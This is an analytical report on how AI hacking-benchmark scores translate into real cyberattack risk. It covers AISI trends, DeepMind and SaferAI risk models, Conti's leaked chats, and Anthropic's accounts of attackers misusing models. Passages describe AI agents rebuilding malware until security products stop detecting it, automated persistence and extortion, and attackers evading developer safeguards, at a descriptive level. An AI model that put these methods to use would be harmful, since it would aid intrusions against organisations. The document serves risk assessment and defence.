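In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they are the start of a new trend or an isolated jump.

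AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple agent framework, so its figures understate what models can do. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the collection is no longer hard enough to measure the most that the newest models can do.

Other weaknesses could push the estimates either way. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have provided timings for those. The trend also rests on few models, although leaving out any one of them moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

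These checks make the direction of change much more certain than its speed. AISI also cautions that the results don't show how well the skills carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### Precautions and findings

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The company's announcement said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, as Fortune (2026) reported. Someone who read only Altman's post could easily have thought OpenAI had confirmed that ability, when it had applied the rating as a precaution.

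The decision to use safeguards is not evidence that a model helps attackers, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would enable $1 billion of damage, and that safeguards costing $50 million would prevent it. The safeguards prevent $100 million of damage on average, so they are worth having even though there is a 90% chance that they aren't needed.

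OpenAI tested Astra working alone in a laboratory, so the "Critical" designation shows what the model can do but not how much it would help attackers. False alarms can also do harm. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by defenders.

Early warnings have had some success in predicting later test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* placed that model below "High" in November 2025 but predicted that capabilities would keep rising rapidly. Three months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High". CTF scores also rose months before scores on CyScenarioBench, a more realistic test that simulates longer operations. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 76% on OpenAI's CTF challenges, yet the later GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench. By September 2026, Astra averaged 59% on it. But one developer's models are a small sample,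 and CyScenarioBench is still a simulation.

The warnings are harder to check against real attacks, because developers act on them. If OpenAI restricts Astra and attacks don't increase, the warning may have been false or the restrictions may have worked. Open-weight models could help show which explanation is right, since attackers can run them without a developer's safeguards. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, one should match Astra's cyber scores between January and April 2027.

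## The case for reading scores through a model of the whole attack

It may take years to learn from real attacks whether a warning was justified. In the meantime, some researchers try to work out what a higher score would change for an attacker. They think a higher score matters to the extent that the improvement eases a bottleneck in the attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's list of adoption factors left out the step of finding that bottleneck.

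### How much a faster step is worth

In a hypothetical operation, a gang spends 100 hours on each victim, 20 of them on exploitation. An AI that makes exploitation ten times faster cuts those 20 hours to two and the total to 82, so the gang works about 1.2 times as fast. If exploitation had taken 80 of the 100 hours, the same AI would have cut the total to 28, and the gang would have worked about 3.6 times as fast.

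Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. When a step that takes a share p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times faster. If exploitation takes 20% of an attack's time, making it instant would make the whole attack only 1.25 times faster.

A skill becomes more valuable as the other steps get faster. Suppose other tools cut the remaining 80 hours in the first version of the example to eight. The operation then takes 28 hours, including 20 for exploitation. Making exploitation ten times faster now cuts the total to ten hours, a gain of 2.8 times. The AI's exploitation score could be the same in both cases.

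Attackers can also change their methods. Perhaps 30 of the gang's other hours go on tricking an employee into revealing a password. Once exploits are quick to develop, the gang might skip that step and break in with a second exploit that takes two hours. The operation would then take 54 hours, but an analyst who assumed the gang would keep its old methods would still estimate 82.

A quick step can also be a bottleneck if it often fails. If half of all attacks fail at one step, an AI that made that step reliable would double the number of successes.

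### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a way of choosing tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack steps that used to be expensive. They propose tracking these costs as statisticians track inflation, by regularly repricing a basket of typical attacks.

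To fill the basket, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. Attackers had asked for help with tasks such as researching published flaws, adding encryption to malicious software and finding sensitive documents in large collections. The catalogue shows what attackers wanted from AI, but not whether their attempts succeeded. The researchers describe it as a record of activity on Gemini, Google's model, so it would miss attackers who used other models.

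They combined the catalogue with records of real break-ins and settled on seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware, meaning malicious software such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, the database trick from the Harbour Parcels puzzle
- zero-day attacks
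- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

The researchers favoured attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, this set of attacks can't show how much AI helps cybercrime as a whole.

They then used cost to identify bottlenecks. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Each expert assessed two attacks and estimated the working days and expenses for every phase, assuming that a Google security expert of medium skill did the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

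Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious tools, accounted for 36% of an attack's cost on average, reconnaissance for 19% and exploitation for about 10%. If AI made exploitation free, the average attack would therefore cost about a tenth less, while making weaponisation free would cut the cost by more than a third. These averages are sensitive to individual attacks, and SolarWinds alone raised the final phase's share from 11% to 17.6%. The 13 attacks were also exceptionally damaging, so their costs may be a poor guide to those of a gang that extorts small firms. A 10% cost rule can also miss a cheap step that often fails.

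Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 private challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs to test AI on the bottlenecks they had identified. The challenges covered exploitation, evasion and attacks on simulated networks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, could issue up to 30 commands in each. It solved 11 of the 50, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

| Skill | Success rate |
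|---|---|
| Operational security: avoiding discovery and hiding who is responsible | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

If each challenge counts toward only one skill, these rates correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success could have changed the order of the bottom two. The order had changed much more by 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did far better at exploitation than at evasion in Irregular's tests. The two sets of tests differ, but the contrast suggests that analysts must repeat the exercise for each new generation of models.

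Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not enable a breakthrough. They wanted to express results as a change in attackers' costs, and they published a colour-coded chart of possible savings in each phase of an attack, but they measured success rates.

If an AI succeeds 30% of the time at writing malicious software, the labour it saves a gang depends on how quickly the gang can check whether its programs work. If checking is quick, the gang can try the AI first on every job and do only the failures by hand, which might save nearly 30% of the labour. If checking takes as long as writing the program, the gang saves nothing. The test doesn't measure how attackers would use the AI, so an analyst has to estimate that to turn the success rate into a cost.

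### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a group led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried to quantify the whole attack chain. They built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Swanda, one of the two sceptics from Cisco, is a co-author. The group adapted DeepMind's attack types because a type such as phishing is only one step of an attack.

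Each risk model uses the same formula:

**Expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% of attempts succeed technically. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. The yearly loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

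The researchers get the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each step, since they assume one failure ends the attack. They put the chance of getting in at 60%, running malicious code at 50%, gaining higher privileges at 70%, moving to other machines at 65% and encrypting the files at 80%. All five steps succeed about 11% of the time, and including four easier steps lowers the figure to 6.4%.

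Several inputs are rough even before AI's effect is considered. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers assumed that 700 groups use larger criminals' ransomware. They then estimated how many of these were the right size, attacked firms of this kind, used both theft and encryption, and got in through software flaws. For attempts per gang, three methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers chose 200.

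The model accounts for AI by linking each input to either Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real flaws from programmes that reward outsiders for reporting them. An estimator reads a description of a benchmark task, assumes that the AI can solve that task and every easier one, then estimates the input, such as the chance of getting into a network. Estimators use BountyBench for the number of gangs and attempts, and for getting in, running code and gaining privileges. They use Cybench for moving between machines, encryption, extortion and damage.

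Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for ransom negotiations because its code-breaking puzzles may indicate how well an AI would encrypt the victim's files. They concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either score.

The table gives the researchers' most likely value for each input, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. "Late-2025 AI" means an AI with the best benchmark results they used in October 2025. The last column assumes an AI that can solve the hardest tasks they selected from both benchmarks.

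| | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8m) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5m) |
| Total yearly loss | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

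The apparent drop in attack success with AI comes from using two different methods of calculation. For the first column, the researchers multiplied the most likely value of each step. For the others, they ran 100,000 simulations and reported the most common result, which can be far below the average when a few results are very high. Using the first method for the AI columns too gives success rates of about 11% and 14%, and yearly losses of roughly $260 million and $590 million. Murray and colleagues consider it unsound to combine most likely values from several experts this way, but their own comparison of averages also shows AI increasing the loss in this scenario.

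Under either method, the range of loss estimates is much wider than the effect of better AI. For late-2025 AI, the high estimate of the yearly loss is about 200 times the low one, while AI that solves the hardest tasks would roughly double the most likely loss. The range is so wide that a government could use these figures to defend almost any policy.

Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle Anthropic tried it on, so the highest setting for Cybench is also no longer hypothetical. Further progress in AI can't raise the estimates that depend on Cybench unless the researchers link those estimates to a harder test.

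### Human and simulated experts

The estimates in the AI columns came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues gave the model five invented professional profiles, such as a malware specialist and a network defender, and used its answers as expert opinions. A human expert checked them for implausible values. The estimates without AI came from published data and the researchers' own assumptions, and one expert reviewed each risk model.

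Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, the one about smaller firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each had to provide 50 estimates per round, which explains why the researchers used an AI for the other eight scenarios.

The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts expected a much larger increase in the total loss, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The ranges in the table leave out this disagreement, so they understate the uncertainty.

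The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Extortion was one of the most disputed steps. Some thought a powerful AI would find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands, while others thought whether a victim paid would depend on company policy and professional negotiators. Many found it hard to infer anything about extortion from a hacking benchmark.

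Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert's estimate for an input with AI was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert ignored the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, even though they had been told that it could also solve all the easier tasks.

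In two other scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The AI-simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is plausible, but the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the narrower ranges.

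### Updating the estimates with new evidence

Murray and colleagues do their calculation with a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which each circle stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates those that depend on it.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks to set AI developers' safety thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They object that most current thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs with undefined words such as "meaningful". Many also don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the AI. One exception is the developer Magic's threshold, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at which AI more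 than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped it.

OpenAI based its current "High" level on what past severe attacks had required, so the level rests on a basic model of the whole attack, but that model doesn't include probabilities. Jackson and colleagues would add probabilities by combining test results, data on real attacks and expert opinion. An expert's opinion would count as a certain number of observations, depending on how confident the expert was.

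The weight given to an expert's opinion can change the estimate a lot. In an invented example, an expert expects 30% of an AI's malicious programs to work, and eight out of ten work in a test. If the opinion counts as ten observations, three of them successes, the combined estimate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If it counts as 90 observations, 27 of them successes, the combined estimate is 35 out of 100, or 35%.

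Confidence may be a poor basis for choosing the weight. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another, whose stated uncertainty had almost nothing to do with how much they disagreed with the group. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

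As test results accumulate, they should eventually outweigh the expert's opinion. But they would make the estimate more accurate only if the test measured the same quantity as the one in the model. A thousand successes on undefended machines would give a precise estimate of the success rate on undefended machines, but someone would still have to judge how much lower the rate is on a defended network.

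### What a risk model adds to a guess

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to a change in any of their model's inputs, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A risk model therefore makes the guess about what a score means explicit but doesn't remove it, and multiplying many guesses can make the result look more scientific than it is.

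Making the guess explicit is still useful because it can show two people who disagree about whether an AI is dangerous that they agree about its hacking skill but not about whether it would create new gangs. Some of the nine experts doubted that it would, because newcomers need money and a criminal reputation as well as skill. Researchers could look for evidence on that question, whereas a bare threshold such as "High" gives them nothing so specific to check.

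A risk model can also show which errors matter most. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI have about a 90% chance of controlling the malware remotely, so even a perfect AI could increase successes at that step by only about 11%. Without AI, the number of gangs could be anywhere from one to 40, so better data on gangs would improve the estimate far more than another test of that skill.

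The results also depend on what the researchers leave out. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimated loss. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance that an attacker gets past a developer's safeguards as another factor in the formula. If that chance were one in four and attackers without access gained nothing from AI, the increase in loss would be a quarter as large.

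They see controlled experiments, which compare attack success with and without AI, as the ideal replacement for expert opinion. Such experiments are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers attacking real espionage targets. The experiments also measure only the AI that exists at the time, so anyone forecasting a future model's effect would still have to extrapolate.

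## What limits criminal and state operations besides technical skill

Some of the experts Murray and colleagues consulted pointed out that a new ransomware gang needs more than technical skill. Leaked chat messages from Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021, show what else such a business needs.

### Inside a ransomware business

A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the messages in February 2022 in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 168,000 of them, from 463 usernames, and traced the Bitcoin addresses members had mentioned.

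Groups like Conti divide the work between operators and affiliates. Operators develop the ransomware, maintain the servers and usually earn a salary. Affiliates break into networks and negotiate with victims in return for a share of the ransom. Where Gray and colleagues could see how a payment was split, Conti most often kept 20% and the affiliate got the rest.

A manager called "mango" sent Conti's leader this list of staff and budgeted pay:

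| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |

The list has 81 people, paid an average of about $1,800 a month. Mango oversaw development and infrastructure, so most of them probably did technical work. The reverse engineers, whose skill hacking tests measure, earned only about $1,460 each. Conti needed technical staff but could apparently hire them cheaply.

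Recruiting for Conti took some deception. The group advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and some recruits didn't know they were working for criminals. When they asked why they had to be paid in cryptocurrency or what their employer was called, managers gave vague or false answers.

The five best-connected people in the chats were all managers, who controlled payments, operations, developers and malware builds. Gray and colleagues conclude that managers were the group's most important members. The chats may exaggerate managers' importance, because staff used the chat server to request salaries and expenses and probably did more specialised work elsewhere. Several senior managers were also highly technical, so one can't neatly separate management from technical skill.

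Conti's partners were also a risk to it. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published its training materials and some of its server addresses. Three criminal forums had banned ransomware advertisements that spring, after an attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline drew a threat from President Biden. Conti's members also disagreed about whom to attack. One of its main developers told a probable affiliate to leave a sports treatment centre alone because the group didn't attack healthcare, yet Conti attacked Ireland's health service.

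Laundering money seems to have limited Conti less than one might expect. Members sent $4.3 million to Gemini, a regulated American cryptocurrency exchange, and $2.9 million to Binance, although both check customers' identities. This was careless, since investigators can trace such transfers and seize the money, but it doesn't suggest the group struggled to cash out.

Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in ransoms and $31.2 million in expenses for Conti. If Conti kept only a fifth of those ransoms, it would have received less than $16 million, about half its expenses. The traced income is therefore probably far from complete. The cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis counted $180 million for 2021 alone.

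### Which attacks are worth making

Most people with weak security never suffer a serious attack. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Criminals usually try an attack on many people at once, so it has to be profitable on average. Even a technically easy attack can never happen because the average victim yields less than the attempt costs.

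Herley's explanation of implausible scam emails follows the same logic. Suppose a believable email brings 1,000 replies, and ten of those people will pay $2,000 each. If each conversation costs the scammer $30 in labour, the scammer takes in $20,000 but spends $30,000. An absurd email might bring only 100 replies, six of them from people who will pay. The scammer then takes in $12,000 and spends $3,000, for a profit of $9,000.

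If AI cut the cost of each conversation to $1, the believable email would earn $19,000 and the absurd one $11,900. The scammer would no longer need to drive away doubtful people, so a convincing email would be worth writing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio still paid real people to make video calls, because users wanted proof that their matches existed. Anthropic doesn't report the studio's profits, so the case shows that AI can sustain the conversations but not how much money they made.

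Anthropic expects AI to make previously marginal targets worth attacking, because it lowers the attacker's costs while leaving the likely payoff about the same. A model that scores higher on hacking benchmarks could therefore lead to more attacks even if it enabled no new kind of attack.

### Keeping the business running

Many criminals rent what they need, such as a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) or a service that floods a website with traffic. According to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, customers of such services now need almost no skill.

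Criminal services need staff to help customers, find new servers when hosting companies ban the service, and try to avoid the police. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) draw on interviews with people who ran these services and argue that researchers had almost entirely overlooked this tedious work. PortSwigger's *Life on the wild side is often tedious* reports that burnout, boredom and low pay were common.

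Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 threads about AI from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They consider coding a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime and see administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth. They found little sign that AI had helped beginners overcome a lack of skill. It had made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, search-ranking manipulation and some romance scams.

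These forums are a poor guide to the most capable attackers. Hughes and colleagues excluded state hackers and serious organised crime groups from their study, and note that people who use AI effectively may have little reason to post about it. But they argue that sellers on these forums would profit from showing that AI worked, so real gains should have left more evidence.

AI may make it harder for criminals to know whom to trust. Forum members complained about people who posted chatbot-written explanations to build a reputation. If anyone can sound like an expert, a newcomer's posts are weaker evidence of skill, and criminals may rely more on partners they already know.

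### What a state operation needs

A state has different constraints, since it can pay salaries without collecting ransoms. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, lists five requirements in *No Shortcuts* (2022): people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. The people include analysts, administrators and lawyers as well as hackers. Most hacking tests measure how well an agent finds and uses exploits, along with some of the skills needed to build tools.

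AI can already help small groups with exploits. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group confirmed several others in its own laboratory.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that criminals and states now differ mainly in intent. That claim is too strong if a state-level campaign needs everything on Smeets's list. The students had exploits, tools and some infrastructure, but a state also has agencies that decide what it needs to know and officials who can act on what its hackers steal.

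Political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a further limit in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A state wants an operation to be fast, powerful and controllable, but improving one of these usually makes the others worse. Russia's NotPetya attack in 2017 was powerful but poorly controlled. It first hit businesses in Ukraine, then spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security.

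Withers blames slow human work for the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so a state can't easily time them to support its army. He expects sufficiently capable AI to remove this bottleneck, though he wrote in September 2025 that AI's test results were ahead of its usefulness in real operations.

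Faster work would ease only part of Maschmeyer's trilemma, because an agent that moves through a network at machine speed gives its operators less time to notice that it is damaging the wrong systems. Withers points out that unreliable AI is less of a problem for attackers who don't mind collateral damage. AI may therefore help a reckless attacker sooner than a state that wants to disable one power station and nothing else. Espionage may be easier to automate than sabotage, since a spy usually wants the victim's systems to keep working.

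### Choosing targets

Anthropic's September report gives evidence on which steps attackers hand to AI. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, chosen because they were the most notable rather than typical. Anthropic often estimates how much labour AI saved the attackers, but it had no similar attackers working without AI for comparison. None of the hacking cases is known to have involved Claude Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's highest-scoring models.

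Current tests barely cover the choice of a victim. In PACEbench, an agent must find the vulnerable machines among patched ones, but it doesn't have to decide which organisation is worth attacking.

In a Russia-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, the operators used AI to gather public information and build lists of people to deceive. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, and their choices followed clear intelligence interests. They repeatedly went after Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and companies that made military drones or their parts. Humans decided which targets mattered and used AI to help find ways to reach them.

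Opportunistic criminals don't need to choose a victim in advance, so target selection limits them less than it limits spies. Anthropic found several operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Their automated systems searched huge amounts of public material for access that any company had exposed by accident, and the operators could then see what the systems had found.

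A group can also find targets faster than its members can attack them. The group that included the Chinese students targeted about 50 organisations around the world, but its members did hands-on work only against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The members may have run out of time or been wary of attacking foreign governments directly.

### Keeping access

A spy may need to keep access to a network for months, and a cyber-range test that lasts hours or days gives little evidence of whether an AI agent could do that.

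The Russia-linked operators automated some of this work. Anthropic found that they used AI to help maintain access to hijacked accounts, and that scheduled jobs renewed the access and collected more data without human involvement. The company also describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political groups and used AI throughout the attack. The activist tampered with one victim's backups, presumably to regain access if the victim restored them.

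In both cases, attackers used automation to maintain access, but Anthropic doesn't say how long they kept it, so it's unclear whether the automation made intrusions last longer or only saved the operators some routine work.

### Avoiding detection

Tests cover evasion better than target selection or long-term access. Even GPT-6 Astra scored only about half marks on Irregular's evasion tasks.

The Russia-linked group used AI agents for a task that such a score could easily miss. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use again. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to rework them by hand.

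An agent that can retry privately until a security product stops reacting needs less skill than one that must stay hidden on its first attempt, so a middling evasion score may be enough. Retrying is less useful against a human analyst who notices an employee logging in at odd hours, because the analyst gives the attacker no immediate feedback.

Anthropic claims that AI has shifted the burden in this contest back to defenders, but it also says that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how often the reworked software succeeded or how long it lasted. The practice doesn't seem to have been common among ordinary criminals in 2025. Hughes and colleagues found no credible reports on the forums of AI making remote-control malware harder to detect.

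### Getting paid

No hacking test described so far measures whether an attacker can turn stolen data into money, so Murray and colleagues had to use Cybench as a poor substitute.

AI increased how much the criminals in Anthropic's cases could steal. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another theft, from a technology provider, yielded more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.

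There is much less evidence about income. The attackers put the technology provider's data on a public website to press it to pay, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the provider paid. A separate Russian-speaking criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data from one break-in, again with no reported result. The clearest evidence of payment in these cases is one attacker's claim to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies the attacker had also extorted.

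The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises the hacking cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". But cheaper theft doesn't guarantee criminals more income if the main limit is getting victims to pay.

Spies instead get value from stolen data by learning from it. The Russia-linked operators had AI extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of it. They also spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system, including its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. An agency that steals more documents than its analysts can read may gain more from an AI that sorts them than from one that breaks into another network.

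### Office work that hacking tests don't measure

Many jobs in an attack, such as sorting documents, negotiation, customer support and recruitment, need language skills more than hacking skills. They consist largely of reading and writing, which general models do well. People who worry about AI can therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the sceptics' point that an attack depends on much more than hacking. AI could be helping with all the other work, in which case hacking scores would understate the uplift.

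Anthropic found people using Claude for administrative work in operations that didn't involve hacking. A Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic used it to draft employment contracts and job descriptions, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude with other software to compare prices for about 40 items per tender and write to suppliers in three languages. Managers and recruiters at the ransomware group Conti did similar work, so a group like it could probably use AI for it too.

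If a gang replaced half its staff with AI, the main benefit might be having fewer people to deceive, manage and trust, rather than lower wages. Conti paid its staff little compared with the ransoms it collected, but anyone working for it could leak its secrets, and one affiliate did.

The gang would also have to trust the company that runs the AI. Anthropic could describe these operations in detail because the attackers used its models, and it banned the accounts it found. With open-weight models, the gang would avoid having to trust a company, but it would need people to run them.

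Operations that depend on how people respond can fail even when the writing costs almost nothing. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little observable interest. A well-written ransom demand could also fail, because a victim with good backups may refuse to pay.

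AI's help with office work is a good reason to think that a model with a low hacking score can still give attackers real uplift, but it is a weaker reason to expect uplift to rise with the score. Models could write job advertisements and sort files before they could complete long intrusions, so attackers may already have gained much of this help from older models. A higher score on CyScenarioBench also wouldn't show whether a model had become better at negotiating.

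Investigators could look for this kind of uplift by tracking how many people an operation of a given size needs. At Conti, a single manager's list named 81 people. The French-speaking activist worked alone, using stolen access to AI, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. That isn't a fair comparison, because the activist had no ransoms to collect and no staff or customers to deal with. A ransomware group that matched Conti's income with ten people would be much stronger evidence.

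## How much skill ordinary intrusions need

Much of the work in an attack needs no hacking skill, and even the break-in can be simple, because many organisations leave an easy way in. People who treat test scores as a warning can argue that a model doesn't need a high score to be dangerous, since one that solves only beginners' puzzles might still help with most real break-ins. Sceptics conclude that such a model adds little, because criminals could already manage an easy break-in without AI.

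### How attackers get in

Two large yearly studies track how intrusions begin. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers only Mandiant's own investigations. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figures for attacks on cloud services.

| Study | Cases covered | Began with a software flaw | Other common ways in |
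|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches in 145 countries, November 2024 to October 2025, leaving out accidents and misuse by insiders | 31% | Phishing 16%, stolen credentials 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant, all cases | Targeted attacks it investigated in 2025 | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | Cloud break-ins it investigated | 6% | Voice phishing 23%, a compromised third party 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% |

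Credentials are passwords and other login details. Pretexting means inventing a situation to win someone's trust, for example by calling a help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a phone.

In Verizon's figures, deception and stolen credentials together account for 35% of breaches, slightly more than software flaws do. Stolen credentials account for 13%, counting only breaches in which they were the first step. Passwork, which sells password software, reports that Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches.

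Some ransomware groups use access that someone else has already gained. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attack began from an earlier compromise, often by a different group. Brokers sell stolen logins, so a ransomware group can buy access and concentrate on moving through the network and extorting the victim, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A group that can buy access gains little from an AI that is good at breaking in, unless the AI costs less than the broker.

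Hacking tests are most relevant to break-ins that begin with a software flaw. The share of such break-ins in Verizon's data rose from 20% to 31% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. AI probably didn't cause the rise, because most of the incidents took place before attackers began using AI widely to find flaws. Help Net Security instead blames slow patching. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. If somebody has already published a working exploit, an attacker may only have to find an unpatched machine and run the exploit against it.

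Other flaws are new when attackers use them. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) says that Mandiant found attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, seven days before a fix or public disclosure. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before disclosure could skew this average. The average also doesn't show what share of victims fell to new flaws, so the 32% in Mandiant's data mixes skilled and unskilled work in unknown proportions.

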